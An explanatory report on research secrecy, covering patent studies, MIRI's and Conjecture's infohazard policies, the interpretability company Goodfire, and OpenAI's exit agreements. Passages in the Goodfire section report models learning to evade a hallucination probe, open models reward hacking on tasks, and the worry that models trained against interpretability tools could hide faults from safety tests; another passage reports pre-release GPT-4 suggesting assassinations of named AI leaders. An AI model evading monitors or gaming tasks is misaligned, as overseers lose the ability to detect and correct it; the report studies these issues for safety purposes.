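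Among firms outside the government's war research programme, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940. The gap came mainly from citations by inventions filed three or four years after the original. Inventions filed after that cited both groups at similar rates, so the secret ideas were not forgotten, but some early follow-on work seems to be missing.

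Gross found no such loss among contractors in the war research programme, perhaps because they could ask for permission to show a secret invention to military suppliers and others they vouched for. The government was also their customer, however, so permission to share may not be the whole explanation.

Secrecy also kept products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new technical words that had first appeared in wartime patent titles. About 10% of the words from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogues, but almost none of those from secret patents did in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 the difference had disappeared. Firms that received many secrecy orders were also less likely to patent in the affected fields after the war, at least until 1960.

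The secrecy orders did achieve their purpose. Words from secret patents became more common in books and other patents only from 1945. This suggests that secrecy can work for a few years, which matters for any safety research that could help someone do harm.

The main weakness of Gross's study is that US patents did not list citations until 1947, so he could not see most of the follow-on work from the war years. He found a similar pattern when he tracked new words instead, but only about 100 of those words came from secret patents. The secrecy orders were also harsher than ordinary trade secrecy, because many firms under them could neither sell their inventions nor get a patent. An AI safety startup that keeps its method secret can still sell a product that uses it.

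### Patent libraries and earlier publication

A patent discloses an invention and also lets its owner exclude others from using it. VoxEU's *How patent disclosure fuels subsequent innovation* explains that this makes the effects of disclosure and exclusion hard to measure separately. Two studies avoid this problem by using cases in which the information became easier to get while the owner's right to exclude stayed much the same.

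Before the internet, American inventors often had to travel to a library to read patents. Only 20 libraries held them in 1975, most in the east, according to a Cato Institute research brief, but many more patent libraries opened in the following years. Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2021), in *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation*, found that local patenting rose by 8 to 20% after a patent library opened, compared with similar regions. Inventors near the new libraries drew more on ideas from elsewhere, and the effect was strongest in fields where patents contain more useful information.

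The new libraries may have taught people how to apply for patents without making them more inventive, and officials may have chosen places that were about to grow anyway. However, an earlier version of the study by Furman and colleagues reports that the boost to patenting disappeared once the internet arrived, as one would expect if the libraries had helped mainly by giving people access to patent documents.

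The other study, *Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2023), uses the American Inventor's Protection Act of 1999. Before the act, the US patent office published an application only when it granted the patent. The act introduced the 18-month rule, which made inventions public about a year and a half sooner. The study compared US patents with matching European ones that the act did not affect, and found that the US patents received more citations, and sooner. VoxEU's *Patent publication and innovation* reports a 15% increase in citations for publication two years earlier.

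Some of that increase may be mechanical, because inventors and examiners can cite a document sooner if it is public sooner. Hegde and colleagues also found signs of less wasted work, as very similar patents overlapped less and applicants abandoned fewer applications. In the working paper, they report that research spending rose by 4% at firms in fields with notably longer waits for a patent, where the act made the most difference.

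Small inventors with the most influential inventions were especially likely to choose early publication, according to NYU Stern's *New Research Debunks Popular Perception that Entrepreneurs and Inventors Prefer to Keep Patent Know-How Secret*. Early publication could let a larger rival read a startup's application and copy the idea, but it also seems to help small inventors show investors and possible licensees what they have.

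### Patenting compared with secrecy

None of these studies compares companies that patent an invention with similar companies that choose to keep one secret. The study of wartime orders comes closest, but those companies were ordered to keep their inventions secret. Any comparison therefore has to combine studies in which different conditions changed.

| Study | What differed between the groups | Measured difference in later work |
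|---|---|---|
| Sampat and Williams | Whether a published gene application became a patent | No important difference |
| Murray and Stern | Whether a patent on a published finding was in force | 9–17% fewer citations |
| Williams | Whether users had to accept a contract | 20–30% less research and product development |
| Gross | How long an invention stayed secret | Nearly 15% more likely to be cited with the shortest secrecy |
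| Hegde and colleagues | How soon an application became public | About 15% more citations with earlier publication |
| Furman and colleagues | How easily local inventors could read patents | 8–20% more local patents after a library opened |

The percentages measure different things, so subtracting one from another is meaningless. Controlling access to information or materials slowed later work in every study that looked at it, while the evidence on patents alone is mixed. If a company is going to protect a method anyway, a patent that really explains it will probably hold back less research than secrecy or a restrictive contract. AI companies file few patents, so the results on secrecy and contracts matter more for them.

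These studies mostly do not establish whether the company would have done the research without protection. They also cannot show how much harm results when a useful safety method goes unused.

### Applying the results to AI safety

A year's delay probably does more harm in AI safety than in genetics. A gene does not change, so a discovery made a year late is still useful to later patients. AI companies replace their models so quickly that follow-on research started a year late may finish after the models it was meant for have been replaced.

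Patent disclosure is also likely to help less in AI, partly because of the 18-month wait and partly because AI researchers already read each other's papers online, much as inventors could read patents at home once the internet had replaced the libraries. Researchers learn something new from a patent only if the company has published little else about the method.

Reinvention is often easier in AI than in genetics. A gene has one sequence, and nobody could invent a different one to avoid Celera's terms. There may be several ways to train a model to be more honest, so a patent or secret covering one of them blocks less research. The main harm from secrecy is then duplicated work.

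Facts about an unreleased model are more like Celera's genes, because they have no substitute. But Celera's customers knew that a public project would release the same data within two years. When a lab keeps its test results secret, outsiders have no release date to expect.

How much publication helps also depends on what readers can do with the published work. Biologists could study a published gene in their own labs, but a researcher who reads about a way to monitor the internal workings of a frontier model cannot try it on that model without the company's help. Results from testing it on a model that anyone can download may not carry over. Publishing such a method should therefore lead to less follow-on research than publishing a gene did, unless the company also gives outsiders access to its model.

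A test that needs only a model's answers is easier to build on, because anyone with an account can run it on a commercially available model. But researchers must still accept the company's terms of use. If those terms don't make clear whether safety testing is allowed, they could deter careful researchers, as Celera's terms deterred academics who were formally free to use its data.

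## Research kept secret for safety reasons at MIRI and Conjecture

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Conjecture kept AI safety research secret because they thought publishing it could be dangerous. MIRI is an American nonprofit and one of the oldest groups working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their developers intend. Conjecture was a for-profit alignment startup in London.

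### MIRI's secret programme

MIRI began a new line of research in 2017. In *2018 Update*, its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that most of the results would stay inside the organisation, a policy he called "nondisclosed-by-default" (Soares, 2018). MIRI would release a result only if it explicitly decided to, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety.

MIRI's researchers were looking for a new way to build AI whose workings would be clear from the start. Today's models learn by gradient descent, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to reduce its errors, and even the developers don't fully understand the result. Soares disclosed that the team wrote much of its code in the programming language Haskell, but gave no technical details.

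One reason for secrecy was that a better understanding of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. Soares compared two ideas from mathematics. Interval arithmetic keeps an upper and a lower bound on each number in a calculation, so users know how large the error could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and a safety insight like it would be fine to publish. Nobody needs probability theory to run an image classifier, but the people who invented machine learning relied on it. Soares thought it was very hard to tell in advance which of the two a new insight would resemble, so he favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

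Soares's other reasons were about speed. Writing up research takes time, and he doubted that many outsiders would benefit from half-formed ideas. MIRI's researchers also said they shied away from ideas that might be dangerous. Under the new rule, they could discuss an idea with colleagues first and decide later whether it was safe to publish. MIRI held closed retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be released without a long approval process, and researchers reported thinking more freely there. These were their own impressions, and MIRI did not compare their output. Soares likened the benefit to "stealth mode", in which startup founders work out of public view.

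Soares expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit staff, raise money and get scientific feedback, and other researchers might waste time finding the same results. He still thought that secrecy would speed up MIRI's work overall.

Two years later Soares said that the project had "largely failed". MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quotes him as saying that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether MIRI had carried out the work badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue parts of the project.

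Secrecy may have contributed to the failure of MIRI's project, since outside critics might have found a flaw sooner. But ambitious research often fails when it is public too, and there was no public version of the project to compare it with. The clearer loss is that another team could repeat the failed approach, because MIRI described it only in general terms. The safety reason for secrecy also seems weaker once a method has failed, although some at MIRI still had hope for the underlying theory.

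MIRI continued to publish some other work. In 2020 this included Cartesian frames, a mathematical way of describing an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings, and infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when no available hypothesis is exactly right. MIRI warned that its public work did not represent its research as a whole.

MIRI changed its strategy in 2023. Bourgon (2024), its new chief executive, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that MIRI would put policy and communications first. It now wants governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. MIRI (2025) says it has a communications team of about seven people and a governance team that has drafted an international agreement, and that it still supports a small amount of in-house alignment research.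 Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a bestseller in 2025. In 2026 MIRI started AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis about AI.

### Conjecture's policy

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in late 2021 and raised about $10 million in 2022, mostly from investors. That July they published Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022). An infohazard is information that can do harm by spreading, but the policy covers only information that could speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. It explicitly excludes information that would only damage the company's reputation.

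Conjecture's policy covers information such as code and techniques for training models faster. It also covers Conjecture's interest in such a technique, even a published one, because news of that interest could draw other people's attention to the technique.

Every project has one of three levels of secrecy:

| Level | Who may know | What it takes to make it more open |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | People on a written list | Agreement of every project member and the coordinator |
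| Private | Listed groups, such as Conjecture's staff or another safety organisation | Agreement of every project member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | Already open |

Leahy, the chief executive, was the coordinator and had access to every secret. He and the project's leader chose a project's secrecy level when it began. Anyone could ask for a new project to be secret, and Leahy needed a good reason to refuse. Keeping a project secret was much easier than publishing it, because any single member could block publication.

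Conjecture used arithmetic to justify keeping the lists short. If each of 30 people independently has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that nobody leaks is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. With five people, it is about 77%.

Conjecture asked staff to sign NDAs that repeated the policy, and it would dismiss anyone who leaked on purpose. Leahy decided whether a leak was deliberate, unless he was the suspect, in which case Alfour did. Staff were to share secrets aloud and avoid writing them down where possible. That makes leaks less likely but leaves less evidence for anyone who later wants to check whether the secrecy was justified.

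The outside reviewers were the main check on the company. The first version of the policy suggested four alignment researchers as reviewers, including Yudkowsky, and said that Conjecture was still asking people to serve. Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), the version on the company's website, still requires outside approval but names no reviewers. Omega, a pseudonym used by critics of several AI safety organisations, pointed out that the policy had no legal force. Conjecture was therefore not legally bound to follow it, although its staff were bound by their NDAs.

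Conjecture later published research on how language models work. One post, from late 2022, covered sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into parts that are easier to interpret. Researchers at other organisations later used them widely. Around the same time, Conjecture moved to "cognitive emulation", an attempt to build AI that reasons in humanlike ways, and withheld details of the plan under its policy. It released a transcription product, Verbalize, in 2023. In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was coming to an end and that he was joining ControlAI, a campaign group. Outsiders still have little basis for judging whether the secret research contained anything dangerous or useful.

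### Does safety research speed up AI?

Both policies assume that some alignment research also improves AI capabilities. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call this the "relative progress problem". They argue that what matters is how fast safeguards improve compared with capabilities, so a finding that helps both can still do harm if it helps capabilities more.

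Training on human feedback can make a model both more useful and safer. Guest and colleagues describe how OpenAI used it on GPT-4 twice, first to make the model as helpful as possible and then to make it harmless. The first round made the model more useful to everyone, including criminals. A tester who tried it before the second round found that it would help with almost anything. When he posed as an anti-AI radical, it suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them.

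Guest and colleagues suggest that researchers consider sharing some findings only with groups working to reduce AI risks, perhaps through national AI safety institutes. Conjecture's "private" level allowed something similar. But secrecy would solve only part of the problem, because a company can also use money or computers meant for alignment to make its models more powerful.

The argument for secrecy is strongest for a new training method that would make models much more capable and only slightly safer. It is much weaker for a finding that a particular model deceives its users, which tells competitors little about how to build a better one. News of an accident rarely helps them either. A company that withholds either as an infohazard needs a different argument, for example that the details would help criminals.

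With hindsight, MIRI's secrecy probably prevented little harm. Soares had acknowledged that the danger of publishing would matter less if existing methods were close to producing AGI, because MIRI's ideas would then have little time to influence capabilities research. Gradient descent has since produced most of the progress in AI. According to Bourgon, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made some people at MIRI think that world-destroying AI might need few or no further advances in algorithms. Soares could not have known this in 2018, when people at MIRI disagreed about how soon AGI would arrive.

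A common objection to secrecy is that someone else will find the result anyway, which makes the decision to publish less important but doesn't settle it. Suppose publishing a finding would do 3 units of good a year by improving safety and 5 units of harm by speeding up capabilities. Secrecy then prevents a net harm of 2 units a year. If another group will publish the same finding in six months, secrecy prevents a net harm of only 1 unit, and the duplicated work may outweigh that. But if the good is 5 and the harm is 3, secrecy does net harm for as long as it lasts. In practice nobody knows these numbers, and the people who estimate them are usually the ones who would have to write the paper or give up the secret.

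### What secrecy costs researchers and funders

Outsiders could not check MIRI's progress. In December 2019 MIRI said it was making "steady progress", though it was disappointed with the concrete results so far. A year later it said the programme had largely failed. The first statement may have been sincere, but donors had no results to examine and so could not tell whether MIRI was making progress or fooling itself.

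MIRI still raised money while keeping research secret, receiving $4.38 million in 2020 from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, and about $2 million from others. An organisation with a strong reputation can therefore raise money despite secrecy, though a new group without one would probably struggle. Raising money was not easy after MIRI moved to public work either. Its 2025 fundraiser fell short of its $6 million target, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million to make up the difference, and the billionaire Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million.

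Researchers also lose feedback and credit. Conjecture acknowledged that asking many people about one's work "helps a lot", and that nearly all ideas are valuable only because they prompt other ideas. Someone who leaves after three years of secret work may have nothing to show the next employer. Secrecy can also be lonely, especially at a startup where colleagues make up most of an employee's social life. Conjecture considered giving people on secret projects a trusted person for emotional support, who would know only roughly what the work was about.

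### Telling safety from profit

Outsiders usually cannot tell from the subject of secret research whether a company is withholding it for safety or commercial reasons. By Conjecture's reasoning, a faster way to train models is dangerous if it spreads, but any AI company would also want to keep it from competitors. A startup that sells its research, such as the interpretability company Goodfire, has a commercial reason to protect its methods even if it also worries about misuse.

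Access lists, need-to-know rules and NDAs strengthen a company's trade secret claim even if it adopts them purely for safety, as Conjecture may have done. The company could later use that claim for profit.

MIRI is a nonprofit and had no product to protect, so profit is a poor explanation for its secrecy. But safety was not its only reason, since it also wanted to save time and avoid having to justify its ideas. A nonprofit may also want to hide a lack of results from its donors, although there is no evidence that MIRI did.

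The best evidence of whether an organisation keeps research secret for safety is whether it gives up something it values to do so. If a company thinks a training method is too dangerous to publish, it should be reluctant to use the method to make its own products more powerful. If it finds a safeguard that rivals could use without learning anything dangerous, it should give the safeguard to their safety teams for free. A company that sells such a safeguard while citing infohazards is probably protecting its revenue, at least in part. Companies should also publish unflattering findings about their own models when those findings would not help anyone do harm.

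Outside reviewers could check much of this without making the secrets public. They would need to see a sample of the withheld projects, with the reason for each decision and a date for reconsidering it. They would also need to be free to report that a secret had no safety justification. Conjecture's reviewers were to have a say only when a project's members already wanted to publish, so they would never have seen a project that the company preferred to keep secret.

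## Goodfire: an interpretability company funded by investors

Goodfire, a San Francisco company founded in 2024, does interpretability research and sells tools for looking inside AI models. Eric Ho is chief executive, Dan Balsam is chief technology officer, and Tom McGrath, who used to lead a research team at Google DeepMind, is chief scientist. In February 2026 it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. The investors included B Capital, Salesforce Ventures and Eric Schmidt, former head of Google.

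Customers use Goodfire's tools to find out why a model misbehaves, to change its behaviour or to monitor it in use. Some also want to learn what previously unknown patterns a model uses. For example, Goodfire examined a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments and found that it relied on their length, which gave researchers a possible new marker for the disease.

Salesforce Ventures describes Goodfire as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit against the shareholders' financial interests. This status would help protect Goodfire's directors from angry shareholders if they gave away a valuable safety method, but it does not oblige them to give anything away. In Delaware, where most American startups with venture funding are incorporated, only shareholders can sue to enforce the public benefit, and the company doesn't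 have to report on it to anyone else.

### What Goodfire publishes

When Goodfire launched Ember, a service for inspecting and steering models, the company promised to release the sparse autoencoders that powered it. It then released those for two of Meta's open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Anyone can download the autoencoders and use them to study those models without becoming a customer. The download page for the larger model's autoencoder, *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50*, lists Meta's Llama licence.

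Goodfire has also published a method that halved one model's hallucinations, or made-up false statements. Goodfire had another AI model check statements against the web, then used the results to train a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity and estimates whether the model is making something up. When the probe flagged a likely hallucination, the system made the model stop and check itself. During training, the probe also lowered the model's reward for hallucinating.

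A model trained this way could learn to fool the probe and keep making things up, so Goodfire ran the probe on a frozen copy of the original model, which training could not change. Balsam called the published account "a bit of a recipe" for this type of work in *Don't Fight Backprop*, an early 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

McGrath said in the same interview that FAR.AI, a nonprofit, had published a more detailed study of such training a couple of days after Goodfire. Keeping the method secret would therefore have given Goodfire only a short lead. FAR.AI found several set-ups in which models did learn to evade the probe, and because both groups published, other researchers could compare the successful version with these failures.

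Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) is about models that cheat on their tasks, for instance by copying a remembered solution when told to solve the problem themselves. Three leading open models cheated in 50 to 96% of their attempts, depending on the model and the test. Goodfire's probes caught cases that another AI missed when it read the models' written reasoning. Goodfire sells monitoring tools, so publishing a full paper gave its competitors something useful, though the paper is also good advertising.

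Much of Goodfire's work depends on other organisations' openness. Ai2, a nonprofit that publishes its training data and code as well as its models, describes how Goodfire used them to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples. This would have been impossible if the training data were secret. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) praised two of Goodfire's recent posts but regretted that outsiders do not know whether the techniques apply to labs' unpublished designs.

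### What Goodfire keeps for itself and its customers

Goodfire's own researchers work with customers on its large contracts, which start at more than $1 million. In 2026 it also began selling Silico, an AI agent that plans and runs interpretability experiments, for $1,000 a month per user. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* reports that Goodfire planned special prices and grants for safety researchers.

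Goodfire's *Master Services Agreement*, its standard contract, forbids customers from reverse engineering or publishing the software. Each side must keep the other's confidential information secret for five years, and trade secrets for as long as the law protects them. If a customer suggests an improvement, Goodfire owns the idea.

The contract also limits what Goodfire can share about customers' models. The customer owns whatever the software produces, and Goodfire may use it only as needed to provide the service. If the software revealed that a bank's model deceives its users, the bank would decide whether anyone else heard about the problem, unless the two sides had agreed otherwise.

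Goodfire is most secretive about what it calls intentional design, which means using interpretability to control what a model learns during training. McGrath told The Cognitive Revolution that Goodfire had both commercial and safety reasons for this. If Goodfire published every step of a line of research and then found that the last step was dangerous, it would be too late to stop. He said Goodfire was being "more cagey than is natural or comfortable for me as a scientist".

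The safety reason is plausible. McGrath said that Anthropic, for example, plans to use interpretability as a final test of whether its models are safe. A model already trained to satisfy interpretability tools might pass that test by hiding its faults. McGrath and Balsam both advised against using their methods on a frontier model for now.

But these training methods may also be Goodfire's most valuable asset, so, as at Conjecture, we can't tell the motive from the secrecy alone. A better test would be whether Goodfire warned other labs if it found that one of its methods taught models to hide. Every lab would need that warning, and Goodfire could give it without explaining how to make the method work. Balsam has since denied rumours that Goodfire has hidden research agendas, but a company can be open about its aims and still keep its methods secret.

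The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, asked whether Goodfire might patent its techniques and license them. Balsam replied by describing the business model and did not mention patents. Goodfire does not seem to have announced any. Patent applications are usually published after an 18-month delay, so if Goodfire has filed any since June 2025, most would still be unpublished. That period covers more than half the time the company has existed.

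### The dispute over non-disparagement agreements

In early 2026, a critic on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, said that Goodfire had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, some of them secret. Such agreements already had a bad reputation in the field because OpenAI had asked departing staff never to criticise it, as *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* describes.

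McGrath replied that the criticism was fair. He declined to give details but said that Goodfire no longer had non-disparagement clauses in its default paperwork, which implies that it once did. He neither confirmed nor denied that some agreements were secret, and he did not say whether Goodfire had released people who had already signed. A company can drop a clause from its standard contract and still use it in individual settlements.

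The critic wanted someone to study whether training against interpretability tools makes models hide their faults, but did not think Goodfire was the right company to do it because of its recent focus on making money and because of the agreements. If Goodfire reports that its methods are safe, readers will want to know whether its former researchers agree. Those who signed such an agreement may have to keep any criticism private, and if the agreement itself is secret, readers cannot tell that the researchers' silence might have a legal cause.

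McGrath accepted that his refusal to give details would make Goodfire harder to trust. He may have had good reasons to refuse, such as protecting the privacy of former employees. There is no public evidence that any of these agreements suppressed a safety finding.

### Why frontier labs are poor customers

The same critic expected Goodfire to sell its training methods to frontier labs. McGrath thought this highly unlikely and called the labs "terrible customers" from a purely commercial point of view. He argued that any lab would want exclusive rights, so the price would have to be enormous. That would give the lab a strong incentive to build the method itself, and its staff would have the right skills. The method would probably also require major changes to the lab's training system, so Goodfire could hardly supply it without revealing how it worked.

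This is an example of Arrow's disclosure paradox. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a method is worth $50 million to a lab, and that the lab could rebuild it for $5 million after learning how it works. Once the lab has heard the explanation, it has no reason to pay more than $5 million. Before then, if the lab thinks the method has a one-in-five chance of working, it would pay at most $10 million.

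If Goodfire published impressive test results but kept the method secret, the lab might raise its estimate to four in five and pay up to $40 million. A startup in this position has a commercial reason to publish its results but withhold the methods, which other safety researchers need.

An NDA would help only a little. Goodfire's standard contract, like many others, does not treat information as confidential if the other side developed it independently. Frontier labs have their own interpretability teams, so a lab that copied the method could say its team had thought of it first, and Goodfire would struggle to disprove the claim.

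The critic doubted that Goodfire's methods would need major changes to a lab's systems, because a lab could apply them in post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model's behaviour. If that is right, the methods would be easier for a lab to adopt but also to copy.

Goodfire can avoid the problem by selling to organisations that could not build the tools themselves. Its customers are in fields such as medicine, finance and government. A hospital is unlikely to start its own interpretability team to save on fees. This may be good business, but a hospital will never train the most powerful models, so a method for keeping those models honest does no good there.

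McGrath acknowledged this difficulty, saying that even an excellent alignment technique would be worthless unless someone used it when it mattered, and that he had not worked out how that would happen. He would not rule out frontier labs as customers, partly because Goodfire might sell them tools for monitoring finished models, which he thought almost certainly harmless. A monitor is easier to sell than a training method because it can run alongside a model without changing how the lab trains it. But it still has to read the model's internal activity, so the lab must either run Goodfire's software itself or give Goodfire access to the model. In November 2026 Goodfire became one of four outside assessors working inside OpenAI, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

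Giving the method away would remove the need to agree on a price. Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that if Goodfire solved alignment, it would not keep the solution to itself for profit. That promise is not binding, and it covers only a complete solution. Most safety research produces partial improvements that companies will pay for, such as a model that hallucinates half as often.

### How investors and buyers affect openness

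Goodfire's investors have paid for research on a scale that donors might not have matched. The February round alone raised 25 times the target of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser. Universities, nonprofits and frontier labs also study interpretability, so some of the research would probably have happened anyway.

In return, investors expect Goodfire to grow. If they valued it at ten times its annual revenue, it would need $125 million a year to justify its February valuation. That would take 125 contracts at $1 million each, or more than 10,000 Silico users paying full price. A company with that target will find it hard to give away anything customers would buy.

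Investor funding has not stopped Goodfire from publishing so far. The company released its paper on cheating seven months after the funding round and has continued to add public datasets. It is harder to tell whether investors are the reason for its caution about training methods, because Goodfire announced the funding and the new research programme at about the same time.

A sale to a frontier lab could change much more. OpenAI explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, four times its February valuation, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while his staff were trying to work out how OpenAI's models had caused security breaches. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam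 Altman’s Eye* reports that he was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who once worked at OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable in another way.

The LessWrong critic had predicted that a frontier lab might acquire Goodfire. An acquisition largely solves the disclosure paradox, because the lab gets both the methods and the people who understand them, and no longer needs to copy anything. The safety benefit could then be limited to that lab. If OpenAI bought Goodfire, for example, it could stop Goodfire from publishing, and rivals such as Google would be unlikely to let an OpenAI subsidiary examine the internals of their unreleased models.

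Researchers at a startup can keep publishing after it is acquired. In 2024 the networking company Cisco bought Robust Intelligence, a startup that tested AI models for weaknesses and sold software to protect them. Before the sale, its researchers and academic collaborators had published a paper and code for an automated way to get past models' safeguards. In 2025 some of the same researchers, now at Cisco, released a language model for cybersecurity that anyone could download. But Cisco sells security products to many companies and does not compete to train the most capable models, so it has less to lose from publishing this kind of research than OpenAI would from publishing Goodfire's training methods.

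Transluce, a nonprofit founded in 2024, does similar work without investors to repay. It began by publishing code and neuron descriptions for Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models for which Goodfire released sparse autoencoders. Transluce and Goodfire were about equally open on this model, but they differ more in their work at OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises independent findings to both OpenAI and the public, whereas Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish some.

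Transluce has less reason than Goodfire to keep a good training method secret, but it would still have to persuade labs to use the method. If McGrath is right that such methods require major changes to a lab's training system, a lab might decline one even if it were free.

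## OpenAI's exit agreements and the ban on criticism

From 2019 until May 2024, OpenAI told departing employees that they could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed a contract never to criticise the company. The contract also forbade them to mention its existence. The terms became widely known outside OpenAI on 17 May 2024, when the news site Vox published an investigation by Kelsey Piper.

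### What departing employees had to sign

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that vests, or becomes the employee's own, after a period of work. Employees usually assume that a company can't take back vested equity, just as it can't take back last year's salary. At OpenAI, equity often made up most of an employee's expected pay and could be worth millions of dollars.

The main exit document was a general release, in which a departing employee gives up the right to sue the employer, usually in return for extra pay. The company offered none. In its letters, OpenAI said that anyone with vested equity had to sign within 60 days to keep it, so employees who signed only kept what they already owned.

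The release also contained a promise not to make disparaging statements likely to harm OpenAI's reputation. The promise lasted for life, according to Piper's report, which Christian quotes in *OpenAI Employees Forced to Sign NDA Preventing Them From Ever Criticizing Company*. The clause listed disparaging statements separately from defamatory ones, so it seems to have covered true criticism too.

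Another clause barred signers from interfering with OpenAI's relationships with its staff, suppliers or investors. Some readers thought this banned anything that might make the company less valuable, perhaps even support for a new regulation. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, thought it only stopped people from taking OpenAI's business relationships for themselves. Signers could not openly compare interpretations, because they had promised to keep the terms secret "now and forever". Anyone who broke these promises was liable, without limit, for any damage OpenAI might suffer.

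OpenAI also pressed people to sign quickly. The blog post *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* recounts two cases reviewed by Piper in which the documents expired after seven days. After one employee declined to sign and went to a lawyer, OpenAI stopped saying that it could cancel his equity and said instead that it could prevent him from selling it. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so former staff depended on occasional sales that the company organised, called tender offers. Someone excluded from these might hold equity worth millions of dollars on paper but be unable to sell it for years.

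A court might well have refused to enforce the agreement, because a contract generally requires each side to give the other something, and OpenAI was offering employees only what they already owned. But an employee with a week to decide would have had to risk most of their savings on winning that argument.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on OpenAI's governance and safety teams for two years, mainly on forecasting, and announced his resignation in April 2024. On 11 May he confirmed publicly that he had refused to sign the exit agreement. The equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case history by AIWI, which supports whistleblowers in AI. Press reports estimated that the equity was worth $1.7 million to $2 million.

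Kokotajlo said he wanted to keep the ability to criticise OpenAI but was not yet sure what he would say. He also pointed out that he still had confidentiality obligations from when he joined. His refusal to sign preserved his right to voice an opinion of OpenAI, but he still could not publish its internal research.

A few other former employees were also not bound by the agreement, because they had refused it or OpenAI had never offered it. Kokotajlo seems to have been the first to describe the choice publicly. AIWI reports that OpenAI contacted him within three hours of Piper's article. He appears to have kept his equity, since OpenAI soon promised not to cancel anyone's.

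### OpenAI's replies and the leaked documents

OpenAI first replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Christian reports that when Vox asked whether this was a change of policy, the company answered only that the statement "reflects reality". The statement may have been accurate, because nearly everyone gave in to the threat and OpenAI had no need to carry it out.

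On 18 May Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised on X. He admitted the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but said he had not known about it and should have. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

Four days later Vox published documents that made these accounts harder to believe. Altman had signed the April 2023 incorporation papers of the company that held employees' equity. The papers allowed OpenAI to cancel the equity of anyone who did not sign a release, to reduce a dismissed employee's equity to zero, and to decide who could take part in tender offers. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* lists Kwon and chief operating officer Brad Lightcap among the other executives who reportedly signed exit terms.

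Altman may have signed without reading the clause, because chief executives sign many long documents prepared by lawyers. Kwon's letter is harder to explain this way, because it stated the condition in one plain sentence. OpenAI was also still using the old terms on 29 April 2024, around the time Kwon said his team had noticed them.

Altman, Kwon and Lightcap answered employees' questions about the agreements at a staff meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day OpenAI wrote to former staff.

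### The release of former staff

In its message, OpenAI said that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not people had signed. NBC Los Angeles reports that the company also promised not to enforce the clauses against disparagement or against recruiting former colleagues. It said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork and release former employees from existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". In a mutual agreement, the company also promises not to criticise the employee.

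The exception probably covers few people, but they may be unusually well informed. Mutual agreements are most likely among senior staff, because an employee needs bargaining power to get a promise from the company in return. Piper said that the people with such agreements included Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and probably the leaders of Anthropic, who had left OpenAI to found it. If she was right about Anthropic, the people best placed to compare the two companies' safety work may have a legal reason not to criticise OpenAI.

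Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) says that OpenAI was releasing "a majority" of past employees. Some emails to them said that OpenAI did not intend to enforce the agreement, while others released the recipient only from particular clauses. One former employee, who had worked there in 2017, wanted to announce the release but realised that the promise to keep the agreement secret might still apply. OpenAI gave permission when asked, but a less persistent person might have stayed quiet. Another former employee noted that the original contract required both parties to sign any change, so an email might not count.

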